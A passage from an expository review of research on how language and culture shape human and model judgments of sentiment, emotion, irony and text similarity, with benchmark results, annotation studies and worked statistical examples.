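| Russian restaurant reviews | 2.29 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Japanese hotel reviews | 1.37 | 0.56 | 1.76 |
| Japanese company reports | 1.11 | 0.66 | 1.64 |
| Chinese restaurant reviews | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.90 |
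| Chinese laptop reviews | 1.36 | 0.61 | 1.64 |
| Chinese company reports | 1.22 | 0.48 | 1.97 |

On all eight sets, the best system was closer to the average rating than a typical annotator was. The comparison slightly favours the annotators, because each one's own ratings are part of the average, and a new reader would probably be further from it. The systems learned to predict averages while each annotator gave a personal opinion, so the result does not mean that the systems understand reviews better than people do.

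Kimi K2 Thinking, a generative model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had no such training. Its ratings were closer to the average than a typical annotator's in English and Russian, but further away in Japanese and Chinese. Kimi's error changed little between languages, while the annotators' error was much lower in Japanese and Chinese. Lee and colleagues found that ratings in those two languages cover a narrower range. They suggest that the annotators may have agreed more closely because of the formality of financial reports and cultural differences in expressing emotion.

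If culture is part of the reason, it affects how people use the scale, and a model can learn little about that from one example. The best systems had 1,000 to about 6,000 labelled training sentences in each Japanese and Chinese set, and made much smaller errors than Kimi. More data of the right kind therefore removed a gap that could easily have been mistaken for a lack of cultural knowledge.

The contest offers a second comparison like the one with Emakhuwa. The organisers machine-translated the Russian restaurant reviews into Ukrainian and Tatar, and native speakers corrected 35.6% of the Ukrainian items and 45.5% of the Tatar ones. The best system's error was 1.19 in Ukrainian, 1.22 in Russian and 1.53 in Tatar. The underlying reviews are the same in all three languages, so the higher error in Tatar is probably due to the systems' weaker performance in the language or to remaining translation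 errors.

The other half of the contest covered political and environmental posts. Errors ranged from 0.55, on Chinese posts about the environment, to 1.80, on Swahili political tweets. Yu and colleagues warn that people may interpret valence and arousal differently across cultures. They also warn that some datasets, such as the Nigerian Pidgin one, are skewed towards positive or negative texts, which can make a system look better than it is.

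### New readers beside the models

Few studies outside English have tested a model and a new human reader on the same sentiment items. In *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues also say that comparisons between models and human judgments are limited in other languages. El Assadi and colleagues still provide the most direct comparison, in which GPT-5 matched as many gold labels as the three human readers did in Arabic, Norwegian and Russian.

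To check their dataset, Dai and colleagues asked two more native speakers of each language, who had not helped to build it, to label 100 of the written scenarios each. The new labels agreed strongly with the gold labels. Scoring the models on the same 100 scenarios would provide another human baseline and allow a direct comparison between models and people in seven languages.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a smaller check without gold labels. Two people reviewed the sentiment and emotion labels that a model had given to 40 texts and corrected those they thought wrong. They agreed with the model about as often as with each other, between 70% and 80% of the time. Seeing the model's labels could have influenced them, so they also labelled texts without seeing its labels, and agreement fell only slightly. With two people and 40 texts, the check could have missed a fairly large difference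 between the model and a person.

Developers can find sentiment scores for current models in European languages on leaderboards that are updated as new models appear. EuroEval has sentiment tests in Danish and other languages. It grew out of ScandEval, a Nordic benchmark that *Encoder vs Decoder* (2024) extended to German, Dutch and English. For Slovenian, Croatian and neighbouring languages, *CLASSLA LLM Evaluation Dashboard for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, 2026) announced a site that compares large language models with older models trained specially for sentiment and other tasks. Like MTEB's scores, the scores on these leaderboards help developers choose between models but do not by themselves show whether people would do better.

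### What makes a text hard to classify

The AfriSenti annotators described what made tweets hard to judge, and some of the same difficulties probably affect models. One is that people often type words without showing how they are pronounced. In Hausa, *bàaba* means dad and *baabà* means mum, but people usually type *baba* for both. Intonation can also change the meaning of a sentence. Muhammad and colleagues give an Igbo example, *à nwèkwàrà mgbe i naenwe sense*, which can mean "sometimes you act with great maturity". Spoken as a question, almost the same words mean "will you ever be able to talk sensibly?" and imply that the other person is a fool. Without a question mark, even an Igbo speaker may have to guess whether the tweet is a compliment or an insult.

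Mixed languages and dialects also caused problems. One Hausa tweet reads "Aunt rahma i luv u wallah irin totally dinnan", which combines English and Hausa with *wallah*, an Arabic oath by God that here only adds emphasis. A reader who took the oath for a religious statement could miss the affection. In Mozambique, some tweets included languages that the annotators did not know, and Xitsonga has two local variants, Changana and Ronga. These are mainly language problems, and a good translation would solve most of them, even for a reader who knew nothing about Mozambique or northern Nigeria.

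To judge other tweets, a reader has to know how a community uses a phrase or who the people in the news are. The Twi word *tweaa* was once an insult but has become playful through online teasing, and young people say *gyae gyimii*, literally "stop fooling", to mean just "stop". A literal translation of either would make a friendly tweet look hostile. In an Oromo tweet, the writer asks "our Jewar" how to get access to OMN, a broadcaster. The gold label is neutral, but a reader unfamiliar with Ethiopian politics might not know whether "our" signals support for Jewar or is just a form of address.

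Sarcasm can involve both linguistic and political difficulties. An Amharic tweet labelled negative comments on reports that a "cruel barbarian" is in chains, and asks whether his captors are also serving him coffee. A model could take the question literally, or it could detect the mockery but fail to identify whom the writer distrusts.

Tests such as AfriSenti may understate how much trouble sarcasm causes. In Mozambican Portuguese and Xitsonga, the AfriSenti team excluded many tweets because sarcasm made annotators disagree. In Algerian Arabic, two more people labelled the disputed tweets, and the team dropped those that still had no agreed label. It also removed offensive tweets, many of which came from arguments about controversial topics. The test therefore left out some of the tweets that would have required the most local knowledge.

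## How language and culture affect similarity judgements

Someone who rates how similar two texts are has to decide what to compare, such as the events described or the writer's attitude. Two careful readers can therefore rate the same pair differently without either misreading it. People also rate the same word pairs differently in different languages, and it is often hard to tell whether the language, the culture or the translation causes the difference.

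### Choosing what to compare

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar means little unless one says in what respect. *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020), a French translation of his essay from the early 1970s, uses luggage at an airport to illustrate how similarity depends on who is comparing things and why. A bystander may compare the bags by shape, size and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination.

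Counting shared properties does not solve the problem. Goodman treats a property as the class of things that have it. Among n objects, any two belong together to exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes, because each of the other n − 2 objects can be in the class or not. With three bags, each pair shares two classes, one containing just that pair and one containing all three. Every pair therefore has the same number of properties in common. Some pairs are more similar than others only if certain properties count for more, and the importance of a property varies with the situation.

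The psychologist Amos Tversky built this dependence into a formula. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, describes the similarity of a to b as

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A and B are the features of the two things, and f measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term covers the features they share, and the other two cover the features only one of them has. The weights θ, α and β can change with the task. In one experiment, 67% of one group thought West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were, while 70% of another group thought the two Germanys were more different. Tversky attributes this to people paying more attention to shared features when judging similarity and to distinctive ones when judging difference, since a well-known pair like the two Germanys has many of both.

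The other options on a list can also change which item people judge most similar. When Tversky asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most like Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. With Norway in place of Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky thought that people now grouped Sweden with Norway, which left Austria with Hungary. However, Norway probably took some votes from Sweden, since the two countries together got 40%, only 9 points below Sweden's original share. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, examined this kind of substitution and reproduced Tversky's overall result in two preregistered replications.

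Once an embedding model has produced two vectors, the cosine between them does not change with the other items in the test, as people's similarity judgements can. It is also the same in both directions, whereas Tversky's participants judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea.

The choice of respect can affect a model's score a good deal. Suppose that one person rates five pairs of sentences from restaurant reviews by the facts, and another rates them by the writer's attitude:

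| Pair | Rated by facts | Rated by attitude | Model's cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The soup was delicious" and "The soup tasted wonderful" | 5 | 5 | 0.94 |
| B: "The portions were generous" and "The portions were far too big" | 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| C: "The fish was superb" and "The lamb was superb" | 2 | 4 | 0.86 |
| D: "The bill was high" and "The bill was high, but the food was worth it" | 3 | 2 | 0.83 |
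| E: "The music was too loud" and "The bread was fresh" | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |

If the gold labels are the ratings by facts, the model's only mistake is to swap C and D. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so its Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. If the gold labels are the ratings by attitude, the squared differences add up to 6 and the same cosines give a correlation of 0.7. The correlation between the two people's ratings is only 0.6. This human baseline is well below the model's 0.9, although both people read every sentence correctly.

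Clear instructions can reduce the problem. For example, the organisers of the news contest told annotators to ignore tone in their overall ratings. But instructions can't remove the problem entirely, because raters still have to decide which details of a story matter.

### The same word pairs in different languages

In *Separated by an Un-common Language*, Leviant and Reichart (2015) tested whether the language of a test changes people's ratings. They translated two English sets of word pairs into German, Italian and Russian. One set measures similarity and the other measures association, which is like relatedness. Thirteen crowd workers rated the pairs in each batch from 0 to 10. The workers lived in the United States, Germany, Italy or Russia, depending on the language of the test.

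On the 999 similarity pairs, ratings from groups working in the same language had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for groups working in different languages. The association pairs showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 within a language and 0.70 to 0.75 between languages. Copying English labels to a translated test therefore introduces errors even when the translation is competent.

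Some of the difference may come from the translators' choices. Two translators working independently chose different words for about 10% of the similarity set in Italian, 18% in Russian and 20% in German. A few pairs could not be translated. Leviant and Reichart dropped "noon" and "midday" from the association set because none of the other three languages has separate words for them, and "football" and "soccer" because their speakers do not make the distinction.

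They also tested two simple models that learned word vectors from Wikipedia. On association, a model trained in one language usually agreed best with people who rated in that language. On similarity, ratings in some languages were easier to predict whichever language the model had learned from, so a model trained on Italian text did not necessarily match Italian ratings best. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

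*Multi-SimLex* extended the comparison to 12 languages, including Welsh, Kiswahili, Hebrew and Yue Chinese (which includes Cantonese). Translators worked from 1,888 English word pairs and had to translate the two words in each pair differently. Native speakers then rated each pair from 0 to 6. The team asked them to reconsider ratings at least 1.5 points from the average of the other raters, and dropped the raters who agreed least with the rest.

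The average correlation between two raters in the same language ranged from 0.53 in Russian to 0.73 in Yue Chinese. Between languages, the correlation of average ratings ranged from 0.63 for Mandarin and Kiswahili to 0.86 for Mandarin and Yue. The two ranges are not comparable because averages over ten or more people are much more reliable than one person's ratings. For k raters who correlate at r, the reliability of the average is about kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), or 0.92 for Russian and 0.97 for Yue. Disagreement among individuals can therefore explain little of the gap between Mandarin and Kiswahili, even if the second round of rating inflated agreement somewhat.

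Differences in how words map onto each other across languages explain some of the variation in similarity ratings. The table shows average ratings for six word pairs, with the reasons the Multi-SimLex team suggests for the differences.

| English pair | English | Spanish | Kiswahili | Welsh | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank – seat | 0 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.1 | Spanish *banco* means both "bank" and "bench" |
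| sunset – evening | 1.6 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2.8 | Kiswahili *machweo*, "sunset", can stand for the evening |
| wonderful – terrific | 5.3 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 5.7 | The Kiswahili for "terrific" literally means "very big" |
| large – big | 5.9 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 | Translators elsewhere had to use words further apart in meaning |
| promise – swear | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 0 | Welsh raters may not have known the word *tyngu* |
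| woman – wife | 0.9 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.8 | Culture or translation |

Only the last of these looks like a possible cultural difference, and the team says translation could also explain it. A model that gave "bank" and "seat" a low similarity score in Spanish would be wrong because it failed to account for *banco* having both meanings, which any Spanish dictionary lists.

Translation from English also affected the overall pattern. Spanish ratings correlated better with English ratings (0.80) than with French ones (0.76), although Spanish is much more closely related to French. The team attributes this to translations diverging from the English original in different ways, which leaves each one closer to the original than to the other.

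Ratings also tended to be more alike in languages spoken near each other, with a correlation of 0.65 between geographic distance and difference in ratings. Neighbours borrow one another's words and share customs, so the explanation could be linguistic or cultural, or both. Differences in ratings correlated just as strongly with differences in syntax. The team doubts that syntax affects the meanings of words and suspects that geography influences both.

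People in different countries also used the scale differently. The average rating was 2.61 in French and 1.28 in Kiswahili. This does not affect a Spearman correlation within either language, but a 3 in French may not mean the same as a 3 in Kiswahili, which matters if a researcher ranks ratings from several languages together.

### Separating language from culture

Leviant and Reichart's raters of Italian words lived in Italy, and their raters of Russian words lived in Russia, so the groups differed in both language and culture. Studies of bilingual people can partly separate the two by testing one community in two languages and comparing two communities in one language.

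In *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004) examined the effects of culture and language on how people group objects. For example, a train can be grouped with a bus by category or with railway tracks by relationship. Bilingual Chinese participants relied more on relationships and less on categories than European Americans did, whether tested in English or Chinese, so the language of the test cannot explain the whole difference.

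The testing language had some effect, as participants from mainland China and Taiwan gave more relational answers when tested in Chinese than in English. Ji and colleagues conclude that culture affects grouping independently of the testing language. However, the experiment does not control for the languages that participants know. The Chinese participants tested in English still spoke Chinese, and a lifetime of speaking it could have influenced their answers.

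Saalbach and Imai further tested the proposed difference between Eastern and Western habits with Chinese and German speakers, and also examined classifiers, the words Chinese speakers put between a number and a noun. The choice of classifier often depends on the object's shape. Rivers and snakes take the same classifier because both are long and thin. If Chinese speakers found a river and a snake unusually similar, grammar would explain this better than a cultural preference for relationships, since rivers and snakes have no particular relationship.

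Raters who tend to group things by relationship may also give pairs such as a train and its tracks higher similarity scores, unless the instructions warn against this. If that happened in one language and not another, a model could lose points for following the instructions.

### Inferring differences in meaning from text

Asking people to rate thousands of words in dozens of languages is expensive, so some researchers infer differences in meaning from the way people use words in writing. In 2023, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, compared 35 languages in four steps:

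1. They trained a separate word2vec model on Wikipedia in each language. Word2vec gives a word a vector based on the words that appear near it.
2. They used Google Translate to find equivalents for a sample of 10,000 English words.
3. Within each language, they calculated the distances between the vectors.
4. They correlated the distances in one language with those in another. If "sun" is close to "earth" and far from "deity" in both languages, the correlation rises.

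Concrete meanings, such as foods and parts of the body, varied less between languages than abstract ones. When Lewis and colleagues divided the words into ten groups by concreteness, a group's concreteness correlated at 0.82 with how consistent its meanings were across languages. Because this correlation uses group averages, concreteness probably predicts consistency much less well for individual words.

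Languages also agreed more on distances within a cluster of related words than on distances between clusters. For example, they might agree on how close "earth" is to "sun" but differ on how close astronomy is to religion. Lewis and colleagues call the extra variation between clusters substantial, but in the Wikipedia data the average correlation was only 0.038 higher within clusters than between them.

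Some of the measured variation may come from the method. Wikipedias differ in size and coverage, and a model trained on less text produces noisier vectors. Even two models trained on different halves of the English Wikipedia would disagree somewhat. Translation also adds errors. Abstract words often have several possible translations, and if Google Translate picks the wrong one more often for "justice" than for "bread", abstract meanings will appear to vary more than they do.

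Lewis and colleagues therefore ran a second test without translation. They used 38,500 essays that native speakers of the same 35 languages had written for the TOEFL, an English exam, in response to 28 prompts. The essays showed the same patterns, and the difference between the between-cluster and within-cluster results was slightly larger, at 0.058. Translation errors are thus unlikely to explain the whole result. But each language had only about 1,100 short essays, which is very little text for training a word2vec model. The learners' command of English may also matter, since low-scoring essays differed more by native language than high-scoring ones.

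Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) had earlier found no link between concreteness and agreement across languages. Slator's *New Research*, an article in a translation trade publication, describes the method. For the English word "beautiful", the researchers found words with similar vectors, such as "colorful" and "love", translated them into French and measured how close the translations were to *beau*. They then did the reverse, starting from the French neighbours of *beau*. They repeated the analysis on film and television subtitles and on a larger web collection, which makes the results less likely to depend on peculiarities of Wikipedia.

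Lewis and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of words and comparisons. The earlier study used words from 21 hand-picked areas of meaning and compared each word only with its 100 nearest neighbours, while theirs sampled words more widely and compared all of them with one another. When they repeated the earlier analysis, they found a small link between concreteness and alignment that grew stronger with more words. They describe this link as negative, which taken literally is the opposite of their main finding. The claim that abstract meanings vary more is therefore less certain than the claim that meanings vary.

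Neither method can show why they vary. Lewis and colleagues suggest that different experiences of the world and accidents of language, such as one word having two unrelated meanings, are both causes and may reinforce each other. Only the differences in experience are cultural in the ordinary sense.

### Words without an equivalent

Some words in one language have no single-word equivalent in another. These lexical gaps make similarity tests harder to translate, because the translator has to substitute a phrase or a word with a slightly different meaning. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether a model's vectors could help find these gaps among emotion words in Korean and English.

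They used models trained on both Korean and English, so they didn't have to compare vectors from separately trained models. They put each adjective into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean counterpart, and looked for the closest word in the other language. That closest word should be nearer when the adjective has an equivalent than when it has none. This held in 94% of the 4,000 variants they tried from Korean to English and 97% from English to Korean.

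A simple classifier then combined the distances from several models. Given a random gap word and a random word with an equivalent, it would rate the gap word as more likely to be a gap 81% of the time in Korean and 76% in English. It found 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but it also flagged many words that did have equivalents. It missed "lovesick" in English and *gigomanjanghada* in Korean. The Korean word can mean either enraged or in one's glory, and a sentence as short as "I am X" doesn't show which meaning is intended.

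The models had evidently learned something about which emotion words lack a counterpart in another language, although nobody had trained them to find such words. This knowledge is still too imprecise to replace bilingual experts, but the experts could use it to decide which translated items to check first.

### Regional meanings within Chinese

Meanings can also differ between communities that share a language. In mainland China, *zhongcao*, literally "to plant grass", can mean to get someone interested in a product. In Singapore and Malaysia, *tiqiu*, literally "to kick a ball", can mean Milo, a chocolate malt drink. A Singaporean would therefore rate "I always ordered a *tiqiu*" and "I always ordered a Milo" as equivalent, but a reader in Beijing might be baffled by the first.

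*RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,607 multiple-choice questions about expressions like these. Native speakers from five regions wrote the questions, and three experts in Chinese linguistics checked them. Some questions have more than one right option, and an answer counts as correct only if it includes all of them and no others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

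| Region | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 85.6 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 58.1 |
| Taiwan | 83.4 | 81.9 | 77.6 | 60.9 |
| Hong Kong | 81.5 | 80.8 | 61.5 | 39.4 |
| Singapore | 79.5 | 42.7 | 57.7 | 31.5 |
| Malaysia | 78.1 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 54.2 |

People are far ahead of the model average everywhere, partly because the averages include some small, weak models. The best model was within 5 points of people in four regions, and in Taiwan and Hong Kong the difference was too small to be meaningful. In Singapore, people led the best model by 22 points. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.1 both date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models.

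The Singapore result is some of the clearest evidence so far that local knowledge can give people an advantage over models. A general weakness in Chinese cannot explain the gap, because the same models did well on the mainland and Taiwanese questions. The Hong Kong result is less clear because many of the questions are in written Cantonese, which differs from Mandarin in both grammar and vocabulary.

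Models made some mistakes because they failed to use knowledge they already had. Telling a model to answer as an expert improved its score in 20 of 25 combinations of model and region. In Singapore, the average gain was about 4 points, much smaller than people's lead over the models.

Zheng and colleagues also used a language model to sort the mistakes of three of the models by type. Misunderstood local terms were the most common. Other mistakes involved unstated social knowledge, such as what people in Hong Kong expect from public and private hospitals. Multiplying each type's share by the model's error rate gives the percentage of questions affected:

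| Model | Local terms | Social knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B | 39% | 10% |
| GLM-4-32B | 21% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B | 23% | 12% |

The two larger models made far fewer mistakes about terms than SeaLLMs did, but a similar number about social knowledge. Three models are too few to establish a trend, especially since they differ in training as well as size. Still, one would expect this pattern if models learned local vocabulary more easily than the assumptions that local people leave unstated.

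## How culture affects sentiment and emotion labels

Two people can agree on what every word of a post means and still disagree about its sentiment. Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko (2015), in *How Translation Alters Sentiment*, describe an Arabic post whose writer had not seen the crescent moon from home. Arabic speakers labelled it negative, but English speakers who read a translation labelled it neutral. In Islam, seeing the crescent moon is associated with the start of a month or a holiday, and an English reader may not know that missing it is a disappointment.

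### From a text to a gold label

Culture can affect labels even before annotation, through the choice of texts. Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *BESSTIE*, built a test of sentiment and sarcasm in Australian, Indian and British English. A small model could separate one-star from five-star Google reviews almost perfectly (a macro F1 of 0.96) but did much worse on two-star and four-star reviews (0.79). The researchers kept only the two-star and four-star reviews. Lukewarm reviews require more interpretation, so local ideas about polite criticism probably affect their labels more.

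For *EPIC*, Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues wanted people from five countries to label irony in English, but the recruitment platform had no available annotators living in India. They instead hired Indian nationals living elsewhere, who may interpret a joke about Indian politics differently from people in Delhi.

Labels also depend on what annotators are asked. BRIGHTER asked what most people would think the writer felt, whereas Dai and colleagues asked what emotion a scenario would arouse. A widow's post about her husband might express grief and arouse sympathy, so both labels could be right. Asking about "most people" also encourages annotators to set aside their own reaction if they think it is unusual.

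Examples in the annotation instructions can settle cases that readers would otherwise dispute. Mohammad and colleagues gave "This expresses truly our relation with Israel" as an example of a neutral sentence. Without that guidance, many readers would probably suspect sarcasm or see a political complaint. The answer options also affect the labels. Mohammad and colleagues included "uncertain or both positive and negative" and set aside the few posts for which it got the most votes. Srirag and colleagues let annotators discard texts with no apparent sentiment. Both choices make the labels cleaner, but they may also remove texts that readers elsewhere would have found clearly positive or negative.

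Annotators' knowledge and opinions also affect their labels. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes a hate speech dataset in which one comment mentions the repeal of 377A. The comment makes little sense to a reader who does not know that 377A was Singapore's law against sex between men. Another comment calls the EFF, a South African political party, a terrorist organisation. Two South Africans can both understand that comment but disagree about whether it is hateful, depending on what they think of the party.

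### Arabic posts read in English

Mohammad and colleagues measured how much sentiment changes in translation. At least ten Arabic speakers labelled each of about 1,200 social media posts in Levantine Arabic. At least ten English speakers labelled a human translation of each post, and at least ten labelled a machine translation. The team also ran an automatic English sentiment system on both translations. The table compares the results with the majority labels from the Arabic speakers.

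| Text | Labelled by | Called neutral | Same label as Arabic speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic original | Arabic speakers | 10.6% | – |
| Human translation | English speakers | 21.8% | 71.3% |
| Human translation | Automatic system | 1.3% | 67.7% |
| Machine translation | English speakers | 27.3% | 57.2% |
| Machine translation | Automatic system | 1.1% | 62.1% |

English speakers called about twice as many posts neutral as Arabic speakers did, even when a person had translated them. The team describes the effect of human translation as real but not dramatic, because the two groups' majority labels matched for 71.3% of posts, close to the 73.8% agreement among Arabic speakers. But the 73.8% is the average share of annotators who chose a post's most popular label, and majority labels are more stable than individual ones. If all the posts were equally clear, two panels of ten Arabic speakers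 would choose the same majority label for more than 90% of them. Real posts vary in clarity, so the true figure would be lower, but translation probably changes the labels more than the team's comparison suggests.

The automatic system did better than English speakers on the machine translations, which surprised the team. This may be partly because it rarely labelled a post neutral. Few of its training posts and few of the Arabic labels were neutral, so it did better by labelling even unclear translations positive or negative. The English speakers could not have known that neutral posts were rare. The machine translations came from an older statistical program that replaced unknown words with a marker, so those results are mainly of historical interest, though the results for human translation are probably still relevant.

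To find out why labels changed, the team asked one person fluent in both languages to explain 100 disagreements over human translations. The judge, who could give more than one reason, cited cultural differences in 73 cases and bad translation in 41. In one of the bad translations, a recovery room became a "refreshment room". For machine translations of the same collection, the judge cited bad translation in 95 cases and cultural differences in only 10.

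The 73 cases are some of the most direct evidence that culture affects sentiment labels, but they do not mean that culture explains 73% of all disagreements, because the team chose posts on which Arabic speakers agreed most and the automatic system matched the Arabic label. The judge also counted some fixed expressions as cultural differences, such as a post that said, roughly, "honestly, I have no comment". Arabic speakers often use this phrase to express a low opinion, much as an English speaker might say "I'm speechless", but a learner could find that meaning in a good phrasebook. A better example is a prayer for God to have mercy on the dead and cure the sick. The Arabic annotators all labelled it positive, while most of the English speakers who read the machine translation labelled it negative. This is probably because the English speakers noticed the death and illness while the Arabic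 speakers noticed the blessing.

### The same posts in five countries

Comparing people's labels for a text and its translation changes both the text and the reader, so a cleaner test gives people in different countries the same text in a language they share. Researchers have done this mostly for offensiveness and irony, which are related to sentiment but probably more divisive. *BESSTIE* covers sentiment, but Srirag and colleagues hired one annotator for each variety of English, and each labelled only texts in that variety, so we cannot tell from the labels whether an Indian and an Australian would disagree about the same review.

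Lee and colleagues asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States whether each of 1,580 English posts was hate speech. Five people in each country judged each post, and the majority answer became that country's label. All five countries had the same label for only 56.2% of posts. To see how much of the disagreement came from individual differences, the team drew two random groups of five from the 25 people who had labelled each post, ignoring nationality, and compared the groups' majority labels.

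| Groups compared | Same label |
|---|---|
| Australia and Britain | 83.7% |
| Two random groups of mixed nationality | 81% |
| Average of the ten pairs of countries | 78.8% |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% |

Two random groups of people disagreed on about 19% of posts, and groups from two different countries disagreed on about 21%. Most of the disagreement between countries would therefore have occurred even without national differences. Nationality has a larger effect for some pairs, such as Singapore and South Africa, whose groups agreed 7 percentage points less often than random groups did. The comparison may understate the effect of nationality somewhat, because the random groups include people from different countries. Comparing two groups from the same country would be a better test, but five people per country are too few to split.

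Other differences between the groups could explain part of the effect. The team recruited Australians, Britons and South Africans through one platform, Americans through another and Singaporeans through a third. Singapore's labels tended to differ most from the rest, which could reflect the country or the kind of person who works for that platform. Annotators in Singapore and South Africa also agreed least among themselves, which makes their majority labels less reliable and lowers the agreement between the two countries. Labels also differed significantly by race, gender and education, but the team balanced only gender.

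Lee and colleagues found that pairs of countries agreed less often when their cultural norms differed more, as measured by a published index (a correlation of −0.66). This is consistent with culture having an effect, but the correlation rests on only ten pairs from five countries. Agreement was also lower for posts collected from Australian, British, Singaporean and South African sources (76.2%) than for posts from an existing, mainly American dataset (80.5%). Local references may have divided readers, but the new posts also included many opinions about divisive news stories, which could also explain the lower agreement.

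Davani and colleagues (2024) looked more directly at annotators' values in *D3CODE*. More than 4,000 people from 21 countries, in eight regions, judged the offensiveness of about 4,500 sentences and reported how much they cared about six moral concerns, including loyalty, authority and purity. Judgements varied substantially between regions, and individual moral values shaped the differences. Two people from the same region who disagree about the importance of authority may therefore label an insult to a president differently. Writing about the same experiment, Davani and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers interpreting labels should consider the values the labels represent, and not only the annotators' demographic categories.

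### Irony, age and nationality

Irony often reverses the sentiment of a text, so readers who disagree about irony will often disagree about sentiment. Frenda and colleagues collected 3,000 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit, 600 each from Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the United States. They hired about 15 people of each nationality and got an average of 4.72 irony labels per exchange. About two-thirds of the exchanges had at least one annotator who disagreed with the others.

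The team then trained a separate model on each group's labels and compared the models' answers on the same texts. Models trained on labels from different nationalities gave the same answer 88% to 97% of the time, compared with 71% to 87% for different generations. The lowest figures for generations involve baby boomers and may reflect a lack of training data, since only three annotators were in that group. But the models for Generations X and Y agreed only 80% of the time, and both had more training texts than any of the national models. Age may therefore affect the perception of irony more than nationality does. However, the national models were not very accurate, and they may have agreed partly because they all tended to label texts "not ironic".

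Casola, Frenda and colleagues (2024), in *MultiPICo*, extended the method to 18,778 exchanges in nine languages, with 506 annotators and about five labels per exchange. The English part is almost exactly the same size as EPIC and appears to be the same data, so it does not provide independent confirmation. The team measured how far a trait such as nationality divides readers with a polarisation index:

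P = (1/k) Σ a(G_w)(1 − a(G))

Here k is the number of groups, a(G_w) is the agreement within one group and a(G) is the agreement among all the annotators. If two men call a reply ironic and two women do not, each group agrees perfectly but the four annotators are evenly split, so P is 1. If everyone gives the same answer, P is 0. The team compared the index for real groups with that for random groups of the same sizes. The table shows how much higher the index was for real groups in the five languages where they tested nationality.

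| Language | Nationalities recruited | Excess for nationality | Excess for generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2 | 19.5% | 12.2% |
| Portuguese | 2 | 13.9% | 15.3% |
| German | 3 | 3.7% | 12.1% |
| Spanish | 5 | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| English | 5 | 4.1% | 16.9% |

Age again seems to matter more than nationality in most languages, but the index is poor at detecting national differences when there are many nationalities. If a text has five labels and the readers come from five countries, there may be only one reader from each country. A group of one always agrees with itself perfectly, whether readers are grouped by nationality or at random, so the real and random figures are identical. In French and Portuguese, where the groups are larger, nationality does about as well as age. Casola and colleagues' data therefore do not show that nationality is unimportant in English or Spanish.

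Indian exchanges provide some evidence that readers judge irony differently when it comes from their own country. When most Indian annotators found an exchange ironic, the index for Indians against everyone else averaged 0.50 for Indian exchanges and between 0.35 and 0.39 for those from other countries. Indian readers may notice local irony that others miss. But the index for Indian exchanges was also fairly high when the team compared British, Irish or Australian readers with the rest, so some of these exchanges may have been hard to judge.

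### What a majority vote leaves out

Most datasets reduce these differences to one answer. Suppose that 100 people label a post and belong to two communities, A and B:

| Community | People | Say "positive" | Say "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 54 (90%) | 6 |
| B | 40 | 12 (30%) | 28 |
| Both | 100 | 66 | 34 |

The majority label, "positive", matches 66% of annotators overall, but 90% of community A and only 30% of community B. A model that predicts "positive" for A and "negative" for B matches 54 of the 60 annotators in A and 28 of the 40 in B, or 82% overall. On a test with a single gold label, half of that model's answers count as wrong. A model that always predicts "positive" gets full marks, although it fails to predict how most of community B would read the post.

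Real datasets have far fewer than 100 labels per text, so chance also affects the gold label. If a project draws five people at random from this population, there is about a 22% chance that most of them will label the post "negative". Two projects could therefore give the same post different gold labels, even if they follow the same instructions and nobody makes a mistake.

Frenda and colleagues measured how well the majority labels in EPIC represented different annotators by calculating each person's agreement with those labels (kappa) and averaging it by group. The average was 0.50 for Irish annotators and 0.41 for Indian annotators. With about 15 people in each group, this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062), but the difference between white annotators (0.49) and Asian annotators (0.41) was. Because the team tested many traits, one significant result is weaker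 evidence than it would be from a single test, but they note that earlier research also found that majority votes left out some annotators' views on sentiment, emotion and hate speech.

These gaps are much smaller than the one between A and B, so knowing a reader's nationality would improve predictions much less than it does in the example. Much of the remaining disagreement is between people of the same nationality, and using one label per country would hide it, just as a single gold label does.

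### Disagreement as error or information

Dataset builders have traditionally treated disagreement as noise and tried to reduce it with clearer instructions, more annotators and majority votes. Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that this approach wrongly assumes every text has one true label. People can disagree because a question is subjective or because several answers are plausible. Plank calls this human label variation and argues that it affects the data, the models trained on it and how researchers evaluate them. *Position* (2026) makes a broader claim in its full title, "Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth".

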